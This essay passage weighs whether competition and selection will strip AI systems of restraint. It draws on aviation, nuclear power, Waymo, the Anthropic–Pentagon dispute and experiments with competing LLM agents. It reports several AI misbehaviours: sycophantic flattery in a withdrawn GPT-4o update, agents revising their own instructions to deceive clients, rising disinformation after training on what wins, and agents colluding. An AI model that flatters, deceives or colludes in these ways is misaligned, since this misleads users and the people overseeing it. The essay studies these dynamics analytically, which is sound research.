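Boudry and Friederich credit customers, regulation and liability law for safety in aviation and nuclear power, but don't estimate how much each contributed. Their contributions probably differed between the two industries. Airline passengers are on board when something goes wrong, so they have a strong reason to prefer a safe airline. Households can't tell which power station their electricity came from, and electricity from a carelessly run reactor works just as well, so household demand can't have done much for reactor safety. Regulators probably did more, as did owners who didn't want to lose an expensive plant.

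If a regulator holds every company to the same standard, an industry can become safer even if no customer pays extra for safety. The nuclear case is therefore weak evidence that markets reward restraint, but stronger evidence against the fourth premise, that nobody can hold unrestrained rivals to the same limits.

Aviation has also had safety failures. Under competition from Airbus, Boeing brought out the 737 MAX with inadequately tested flight-control software, and two crashes within months of each other killed 346 people. Airlines cared about safety, but they had been happy to buy the aircraft because they couldn't see this danger in time.

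Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from these industries in two ways, one of which is its breadth of use. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known ways for a reactor to fail, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core. AI could help a terrorist make a bioweapon, concentrate political power or seize computing resources, and regulators may not think of every danger in advance. Boudry and Friederich reply that a technology with many uses will also go through many kinds of testing, so a wide range of people with foresight will select against bad behaviour. This is a reasonable answer to the prediction that AI will become selfish, but regulators, who did much of the selecting in the nuclear case, could still miss dangers.

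The other difference is that AI models are opaque. Engineers understand them much less well than they understand reactors and aircraft. Boudry and Friederich reply with their comparison to plant breeders, some of whom still bombard seeds with radiation to cause random mutations and keep the plants that turn out well. But breeders can judge the result directly, for example by tasting a potato. Buyers can reward a limit on an AI model only if they can see its effects, and opacity makes it harder to tell whether the model has the limit at all.

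### Companies that buy agents

A company that buys an AI agent suffers if the agent deletes the company's records or misquotes its prices, so it should be willing to pay for reliability, which some limits improve.

Suppose an agent has to check with a person before doing anything irreversible, which takes $10 of staff time per job. Without this check, one job in 5,000 goes badly wrong and costs the company $100,000. The check therefore saves an average of $20 per job, twice what it costs. But a company with 500 jobs a year has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an accident that year even without the check. It would probably spend $5,000 on staff time and see no benefit, so a salesperson with a faster agent might easily persuade it to switch. An insurer covering a thousand companies of this size that don't use the check would see about a hundred accidents a year, and could charge those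 companies more.

The buyer may also escape part of the harm. Let *h* be the average harm that a limit prevents per job, *m* the fraction of that harm that would fall on the buyer, and *q* the fraction of the buyer's own harm that the buyer knows about and takes into account. If the limit costs *a* per job, the buyer will pay for it only when

$$q\,m\,h > a$$

In the example, the limit prevents $20 of harm (*h*) and costs $10 (*a*), so a buyer who bears all the harm and knows it will choose the careful agent. If half the harm falls on strangers and the buyer notices only half of the rest, the limit is worth $5 to the buyer. That buyer will choose the agent without it, even though the limit saves society twice what it costs.

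Sales figures rarely show why buyers chose a product. According to company figures reported in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, about 500 federal, state and local government organisations were using Anthropic's Claude models in October 2026, and usage in federal civilian agencies had grown roughly 20-fold in a year. These buyers clearly didn't avoid a developer known for its limits. But Anthropic had been offering federal agencies access for $1 per user, and its new agreement gave government bodies a 40 per cent discount. The benefits it advertised were mostly time savings, such as those in a four-week pilot in Utah, where 71 per cent of participants reported saving at least 20 hours. The agencies may have valued Claude's restraint, or they may have wanted a capable model at a low price.

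### Users who like to be flattered

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, predicts almost the opposite of Hendrycks's selfish AI. Living things had to compete for resources, so natural selection gave them a drive to survive and dominate. People select AI systems for usefulness instead. The market does some of this selecting, and training does it much faster by strengthening the responses that people like. Heylighen concludes that AI will be submissive and even sycophantic, pleasing its users rather than trying to control them.

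Hendrycks and Heylighen also both expect selection to produce sycophancy. When a model has information that the person rating its answers lacks, training rewards answers that match the rater's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Under Hendrycks's definition, sycophancy that harms the user can count as selfish, even if the system has no selfish motive. Heylighen calls sycophancy the opposite of selfishness because he is thinking of motives.

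In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Users thus rewarded flattery through their ratings until it became so obvious that people complained.

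Less obvious flattery may persist longer. Heylighen worries that chatbots will agree with people who have unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make them more extreme. He cites cases in which people became psychotic or killed themselves after such encouragement. Such users may give good ratings throughout, because the harm builds up over many pleasant conversations.

Heylighen's account of how animals acquired values helps explain why this selection goes wrong. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, so taste eliminates the bad choice before natural selection eliminates the animal. Taste is sometimes wrong, as when a poisonous fruit is sweet, but evolution weeds out animals whose taste systematically misleads them. A user's approval is a similar shortcut for judging whether an AI system is useful. When that approval is mistaken, though, the user suffers and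 the model keeps its good rating, so somebody else, such as the developer or a court, has to correct the mistake.

A submissive system isn't necessarily restrained, because restraint sometimes requires refusing what a user wants. Selection for pleasing users works against such refusals. Even if Heylighen is right that AI won't seek power, a perfectly obliging system would still help a fraudster write scam messages to pensioners. Heylighen thinks the real challenge is to get models to apply the ethical values they have learned from human writing, and those values will often conflict with a user's wishes.

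Some people who dislike refusals turn to open-weight models that somebody has altered to comply with almost any request. The number of such models is a poor measure of demand, because publishing one is easy and doesn't mean that anybody uses it. Restrained models sometimes refuse harmless questions, so some of these users may only want a model that answers reasonable ones. A developer can win them back by making its safeguards more precise, but it can't win back people who want help with fraud without removing its restrictions on fraud.

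### What the Pentagon wanted

In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on the use of its model, Claude. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February, Anthropic refused to drop the limits, with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake.

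The Pentagon could have bought another model, but President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. His order also required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, so a firm that made aircraft parts for the Pentagon would have had to stop using Claude even for payroll.

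In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, and ruled the supply-chain-risk designation unlawful. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude and found it reasonable for the department to fear that the company might stop the model from performing national-security work. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the designation depended on its actions.

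The difference affects how much the case supports the third premise. If the government was punishing speech, a developer could perhaps avoid trouble by keeping the same limits quietly. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the limits themselves were enough to justify excluding the product. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) described that request as still pending on 10 November.

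A capable enough product can apparently keep buyers interested even when they strongly resent its limits. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* adds that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic, and sought its next model, after calling the company a security threat.

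The ban on mass surveillance protected ordinary Americans and gave the Pentagon no benefit, while the ban on autonomous weapons partly protected the military itself. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* describes Anthropic's argument that current models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and an unreliable weapon may kill soldiers on its own side. The Pentagon rejected both limits because it didn't want a private company deciding how it could use its tools. The dispute shows that a developer can lose a great deal by insisting on its own limits, but it doesn't show that armies always prefer unrestrained weapons, because the Pentagon might have accepted similar limits if it had written them itself.

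Anthropic estimates that the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, more than any company had ever raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. Investors were presumably paying for expected growth rather than for restraint, but they evidently didn't think the limits would ruin the company.

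### Driverless cars

Regulators reward restraint by restricting companies whose products fail in public. Driverless taxis are a good example because Waymo, the US market leader, has both an excellent safety record and a series of embarrassing failures.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. It also calculates that crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 per cent less frequent. An outside study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result, with 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

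The advantage varied widely by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. The study also didn't cover freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes.

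Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 but suspended them in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to fix the problem and resumed the rides in July. In the autumn, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

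According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the Californian order did not apply. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing the freeways could change the length of trips and the cost of a Waymo compared with an Uber or a Lyft. The incidents therefore put the company at a competitive disadvantage even though they reportedly hurt nobody.

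Regulators have treated other companies similarly. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver. Tesla came under federal investigation one day after it launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In this market, a company that loosened its limits to expand faster could soon be allowed to drive in fewer places.

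People may punish conspicuous mistakes more than danger. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* adds that people remember recalls more than statistics. This pressure gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent failures that people film than failures that appear only in statistics. The freeway ban isn't clearly an overreaction, though, because Waymo's good safety figures come from other roads and its first attempt at a fix had failed.

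### When the harm falls elsewhere

When a robotaxi drives into a closed lane, people can easily notice it and tell which company is responsible. Federal rules require companies to report even minor crashes, and a regulator can withdraw a permit within weeks. In the inequality, reporting raises *q* because buyers and officials learn about harm they would otherwise have missed. Fines and lost permits raise *m* because the company then bears a loss when it harms strangers.

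Most AI agents work out of sight. If an agent harvests personal data, the people it harms may never find out, let alone learn which model did it. Similarly, a model with weak biological safeguards could sell well for years before anyone misused it, and by then the executives who chose it might have changed jobs.

Customers, users and governments therefore reward some limits much more than others. A company will pay for an agent that tells it the truth and asks before deleting its files, at least once it has heard about enough accidents. The third premise is probably false for limits like these, but it is much more plausible for limits that protect people other than the customer, unless a government or court acts on their behalf.

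The premise is strongest for limits meant to prevent a very large disaster. Suppose a cap on one company's use of computing power would reduce the expected damage to the world by $1 million a year, and the company would bear a thousandth of that damage. Even if the company understood the risk perfectly, the cap would be worth only $1,000 a year to it.

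## What selection did to competing language-model agents

In a simulated market, researchers can set the rewards and watch which AI agents spread. Some of these experiments remove unsuccessful agents and copy successful ones, which is selection. Others train a single model on whatever won, or let an agent rewrite its own instructions after seeing its results. In the Price equation, selection is the covariance term, while training and self-revision belong to the term for changes within a lineage. Only the experiments with selection among agents directly test the claim that some systems outcompete others, but the rest help show how a system might lose its restraints without being replaced by a competitor.

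### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents over 25 rounds. Each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task.

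Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and computation was free. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

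Each market ran ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where errors brought fines, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where only tokens cost money. Tokens per answer rose from 312 to 443 in the market with fines and fell from 309 to 160 in the token market. By the final rounds, prompts in the market with fines contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

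The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent with 37 per cent accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round in the market with fines, and an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 in the market with token charges, so either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. Agents facing fines broke even at 80 per cent accuracy, and the population rose well above that. Agents facing token charges broke even at 100 tokens, but the average agent was still writing 160 when the experiment stopped. This probably explains why about two agents a round went bankrupt in the token market, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single member of the original 20.

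Some of these changes could have come from the rewriting alone. If Claude tends to add advice about working carefully when it varies a prompt, accuracy will rise even when accurate agents have no advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition without money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

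Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out a bias in the rewriting. For both markets, 67 per cent is therefore a safer baseline than 37 per cent. Against that baseline, selection raised accuracy by 27 percentage points where agents were fined for errors and lowered it by 57 where they paid for tokens. The rewriting could also explain the extra tokens that agents wrote in the market with fines, since the neutral condition produced a similar increase.

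The agents could not have schemed to profit from the market's rules, because they had no information about how it paid or that they could go bankrupt. They also never received feedback on whether their answers were correct, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had none of this information either. Agents in both markets started with the same kinds of prompts and saw the same problems, so no strategy of theirs can explain why the populations moved in opposite directions. The markets differed only in which prompts remained to be copied. The survivors look as if they had planned their success, as do Alchian's motorists on the one road with petrol stations.

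This result doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute about blind and directed selection. The researchers chose the payment rules, but nobody chose or wanted inaccurate agents. A company that judged its agents by the monthly computing bill might also select for inaccuracy by accident, while believing it was breeding them carefully.

### Why accuracy collapsed

Biologists call two traits correlated when they tend to occur in the same individuals, like blue eyes and deafness in white cats. Selection on one also shifts the other. In the arithmetic market, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. A language model multiplies large numbers much more reliably when it writes out the intermediate steps, so the agents that wrote least also made the most mistakes. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, which means it came from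 the model and not from the payment rules.

The Price equation shows how an unpriced trait can disappear. Let *x* be an agent's token use, *z* its accuracy and *w* its fitness. Suppose that each extra token raises accuracy by *b* on average, and that the remaining differences in accuracy have no connection with fitness. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,x)$$

When tokens cost money, agents that write more are less fit, so Cov(*w*, *x*) is negative and selection reduces token use. If *b* is positive, accuracy falls too, even though accuracy itself doesn't affect an agent's survival. If *b* were zero, as it roughly would be if every agent had a calculator, selection could reduce token use by any amount without affecting accuracy.

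The more restrained agents won in the token market because an instruction to write nothing limits computation, but that restraint also made them useless. The evolutionary argument is mostly about other kinds of restraint, though following some of those takes extra computation. Suppose a purchasing agent's prompt tells it to check every supplier against a list of sanctioned firms, which takes 200 tokens each time. A company that kept copying its cheapest agents could lose this check without anyone deciding to ignore sanctions.

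### Selection in games of cooperation

In arithmetic, an agent's gain doesn't conflict with anyone else's. Other researchers have used games in which an agent can give something up to benefit others, which is closer to obeying a limit that protects strangers.

In an early experiment of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) gave 12 agents ten units each and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, the donor could give any amount, and the recipient received double that. All the agents gain if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping its units. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

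Cooperation rose over the generations when the agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, it rose in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of between 50 and 54 per cent of its money, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. The rule for survival was the same throughout, so its effect depended on the underlying model and, apparently, on small differences at the start.

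The experiment mixed selection with learning, so selection only partly explains how the agents' generosity changed. In six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, the survivors were more generous than the agents they displaced. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, so Claude may have drifted towards generosity each time it wrote a new strategy. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition to separate this drift from selection. They had also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for it.

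Later studies isolated selection by having models write fixed strategies and then simulating which ones spread. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in the prisoner's dilemma (*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*). In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the three types of strategy started in equal numbers in a population of 12, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

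Zúñiga Bolívar also ran simulations that began with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and in which one move in ten went wrong at random. Aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. If the strategies had made no difference, they would have taken over in 67 per cent of runs, because they began as two-thirds of the population. They exceeded that figure in only three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

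The size of the group seems to matter more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who told their AI assistants to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users compared results and were more likely to copy a setup that had earned more. In groups of four, between 18 and 56 per cent of users ended up with collective assistants, depending on the game, compared with 9 to 19 per cent in groups of 64. In a game about a shared resource, such as a forest, welfare fell from 91 to 15 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible outcome and 100 the best. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching assistants, either of which could slow the decline.

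Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran selection on five commercial models. Six players with 40 units each could pay into a common fund over ten rounds, and if the fund fell short of 120, a catastrophe might destroy all their remaining savings. If players *i* and *j* in the same group pay in totals of *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the difference between their expected payoffs is

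$$u_i - u_j = c\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where *c* is 1 if the group reaches the target, and otherwise the chance of escaping catastrophe. Unless the catastrophe is certain, whoever pays less comes out ahead of the others in the group, even when the missing payment ruins them all.

When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games with selection, compared with 76 per cent when models were picked at random. When a population of 30 was mixed at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, whenever the risk was moderate or high. In this larger population, an agent that made its own group miss the target did worse than agents in other groups. The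 favoured model had already changed when the population was seven or eight agents.

Larger groups hurt cooperation in one study and a larger population helped it in the other, but the results are compatible. In both studies, agents cooperated more when groups were small compared with the whole population, because they had more to gain from belonging to a successful group and less from beating their neighbours. Huynh and colleagues cite a similar finding by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. The leading AI developers may be more like the single group of six, since there are few of them and each gains when a direct rival falls behind.

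### Training a model on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens to a model when its developer trains it to win. They had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The figures below come from a variation in which the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

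The trained models won slightly more than half of their contests against their untrained versions. Qwen won 50.5 per cent in sales, 53.0 per cent in elections and 57.5 per cent on social media, while Llama won 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 per cent in the same settings. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The table gives the percentage of messages that a separate model flagged as harmful before and after training.

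| Setting and harm | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

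Nine of the ten rates rose, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. For sales and elections, the competitive gain in the abstract comes from one model or training method and the harms from another, which makes the link between them look stronger than it is.

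Harm and winning were less closely linked than the idea of a bargain suggests. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won barely more than half of its sales contests, so it gained almost nothing. Llama got better at attracting readers on social media while spreading less disinformation than before. Audiences seem to have rewarded a livelier style, which sometimes came with falsehoods, as silence came with inaccuracy in the arithmetic market.

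The changes in this experiment came from training, not from one agent displacing another. They show how a restraint such as a rule against lying can weaken from one version of a product to the next while its developer pays attention only to sales.

### Agents that revise themselves

An agent can also change after release, without any training, by keeping notes on what worked. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and timetable, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. After a session, the agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When the original instructions did not mention deception, this single revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6 to 48 per cent and Qwen's from 8 to 44. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim also rose, from 64 to 78 per cent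 for GPT-5 and from 52 to 68 per cent for Qwen.

Before any revision, the six models tested had already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, so they had little honesty to lose. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once a population has adopted it. Testing that would have required a population for honest agents to invade, but the study had none, and each agent revised only itself, once.

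Agents instructed to favour honesty when they revised themselves also won often, and Gemini won every one of the main contests this way. But about 40 per cent of these agents' turns still contained deception, so the experiment doesn't show whether a truthful bidder could have competed. Gemini and Kimi even made more deceptive claims under these instructions (over five per session) than when they revised themselves without guidance (under four). Deceptive strategies carried over better to unfamiliar contests. When Qwen took a strategy from one scenario into nine others, it won all of them after revising itself to deceive, and 67 per cent after revising itself to be honest.

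Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents can abandon a useful habit even when they have no rivals. Their agents could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 points from their score, or by unaided reasoning, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improves the expected score on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points, compared with 10 percentage points on a hard problem.

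The agents went through several rounds of easy problems, kept a record of their rewards, and then faced hard ones. A small Qwen model that Han and colleagues had trained to use the tool used it on 57 per cent of hard problems at first and on 17 per cent after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent. The agent had learned that it didn't need the tool for easy problems and wrongly applied that lesson to hard ones. After months without needing a person's approval, a company's agent might likewise fail to ask for it when it should.

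In another of their tests, eight agents decided over three rounds whether to collude. Colluders gained 20 per cent if enough agents joined in and lost 20 per cent otherwise. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion cut the initial rate from 77 per cent to 57 or 36 per cent, depending on the method, but the rate climbed again once the agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion nearly died out. Behaviour spread between agents, which brings this experiment closer to selection, but no agent was eliminated, and each decided for itself whether to follow the others.

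The effects of training against bad behaviour sometimes lasted. In a six-round bargaining game, violations stayed low for a model that Han and colleagues had trained to stick to its assigned side, but increased for the untrained version.

### Buyers, fines and developers

Selection in the arithmetic market removed a trait that any customer would value when nobody paid for it, and strengthened it when mistakes were expensive. These results support the mechanism behind the evolutionary argument, but not a general tendency for selection to make systems worse, because the direction depended on the payment rule.

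A real buyer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. Suppose the token charge stayed in place but customers paid only for correct answers, at a price *P*. The average agent from the end of the market with fines was right 94 per cent of the time and used 443 tokens, while its counterpart from the token market was right 10 per cent of the time and used 160. The accurate agent earns more if

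$$0.94P - 443 > 0.10P - 160$$

which means that *P* has to be above about 337 units. Below that price, the silent agent still does better, even though the customer checks every answer. Checking therefore isn't enough to preserve accuracy unless a right answer is worth more to the customer than the computation it takes.

Law could supply the missing incentive for honesty. The 500-unit fine worked much like a penalty for a defective product, except that it was immediate and applied to every error. El and Zou point out that a false claim about a watch case could break US consumer-protection law, but their simulated sellers faced no regulator. If a regulator penalized only one false claim in a hundred, the penalty would have to be about a hundred times larger to have the same average effect.

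The experiments also do not include developers who intervene. In the arithmetic market, Claude could rewrite every line of a parent's prompt, but a company could protect a safety rule from changes and test each new version before copying it. It could also withdraw an agent that made money but behaved badly, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

None of these studies tracked a limit such as an off-switch or a ban on breaking the law through many generations of competing agents. Researchers could adapt Pilgrim and colleagues' design to do this. They would put the rule in half of the original prompts, let agents earn extra money by breaking it, and vary the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. They would again need a neutral condition, because a model can also drop a rule by chance when it rewrites a prompt.

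## When selection favours restraint

In the arithmetic market, careful agents spread because the researchers fined careless ones. Restraint also exists in nature, where nobody sets fines, and biologists have found several ways selection can favour it. These mechanisms count against the argument's third premise, that selectors don't reward restraint enough to offset its disadvantages.

Biologists face much the same puzzle as people who think about AI. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* treats restraint in using a shared resource as a form of altruism, because a slow feeder is worse off while the whole group benefits. Fast feeders should therefore displace slow ones, even if the group then runs out of food.

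Kinship can prevent this. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread when

$$rB > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene that leads its bearer to give up one offspring can spread if the sibling it helps gains more than two.

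Reciprocity can benefit a helper even if the recipient isn't a relative. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night, and a bat that shares blood may later need some itself. Reciprocity works only if the animals meet repeatedly or learn which of them are helpful.

Group structure protects restrained individuals that live mostly among others like themselves. *Evolutionary Principles and Synthetic Biology* describes a virus that researchers engineered to make an enzyme that attacks the protective coat of certain bacteria. When the engineered virus grew on its own, it multiplied more than an ordinary virus. When the two grew together, the engineered virus multiplied less than the ordinary one, because the ordinary virus grew faster to begin with and could use the enzyme without making any.

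Animals can also police each other. A honeybee worker can lay eggs, but other workers eat most of them, so she gains little by trying. Policing allows selection to favour restraint even when the individual gains nothing from it, as long as abandoning it would leave that individual worse off.

### Viruses that spare their hosts

In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues showed how much group structure can matter. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in large networks of small, separate populations. The viruses tended to die out wherever they killed all the bacteria, so they could last only by moving to other populations before that happened. The researchers let the viruses move only between neighbouring populations in some networks and between any populations in others.

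Two kinds of virus evolved. "Rapacious" strains used up their hosts quickly and beat "prudent" strains whenever the two shared a population, but prudent strains produced more viruses when they had a population to themselves. The researchers changed only the pattern of migration. Prudent strains came to dominate where migration was local, and rapacious ones where it was unrestricted.

*The Adaptive Evolution of Virulence*, a review of the theory, explains why local movement has this effect. An aggressive virus soon infects every host nearby. If it can't travel far, it then runs out of hosts, whereas a milder virus still has healthy ones around it. With unrestricted movement, the aggressive virus can always reach new hosts.

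Restraint of this kind is easy to lose. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted Migration Favours Virulent Pathogens in Experimental Metapopulations*, traced the rapacious strategy to mutations at a single place in the T4 genome. Prudent strains therefore need continual protection. Groups generally have to disperse and re-form before selfish mutants can take over, according to *Challenges in Predicting the Evolutionary Maintenance of a Phage Transgene*, a paper about viruses engineered to carry an extra gene. Separation into groups may not be enough. The theory in *Metapopulation Heterogeneities in Host Mobility, Productivity, and Immunocompetency Always Increase Virulence* predicts that differences between local populations, such as in host birth rates or movement, always favour more virulent pathogens.

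An AI agent that cheats its customers is in a similar position to the rapacious virus. In a small town it would run out of people to cheat as word got around, but online it can keep finding customers who haven't heard. Most AI products sell worldwide from launch, so their market is more like the unrestricted network, where restraint lost. An agent that a hospital group runs only on its own computers would be closer to local movement, because the group suffers from any damage the agent does.

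Whether restraint is an advantage may also depend on timing. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* cites an experiment with another virus in which virulent strains did best early in an epidemic, while uninfected hosts were plentiful, and dormant strains did better later. If AI markets behave similarly, careless agents should do best while there are still many first-time buyers.

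### Altruism and enforcement

Hendrycks considers kinship, reciprocity and group selection, and thinks they would make AI systems favour one another at people's expense. Hendrycks observes that people seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer in return, and that people may one day have as little to offer AI. Kinship gives even less reason for hope, since people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and few people would want AI to treat them the way people treat cows. Group selection produces kindness within groups but viciousness between them, as in chimpanzee troops, and a group of AIs would do better without people unless people added something useful.

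The point about kinship is sound. Two copies of the same agent have a relatedness close to 1, so selection can favour a copy that sacrifices itself to save two others. Between an agent and its user, relatedness in Hamilton's sense is practically zero. (Hendrycks states the condition the wrong way round, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, but the conclusion follows from the correct version.)

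The raven comparison is weaker because it equates surpassing people with no longer needing them. A highly capable system that runs on rented servers still needs somebody to pay for them. Reciprocity with people could therefore last long after AI surpasses them at most tasks, and would end when AI systems could get their own chips, electricity and repairs.

But the reply only addresses whether AI systems would be kind to people, and restraint doesn't depend on kindness. Honeybee workers that don't lay eggs aren't holding back out of kindness to other workers. Similarly, a cap on computing power can hold because the server owner enforces it, and a ban on deceiving customers can hold because the developer would otherwise lose its licence. Neither limit requires the agent to value people or its lineage to be related to them.

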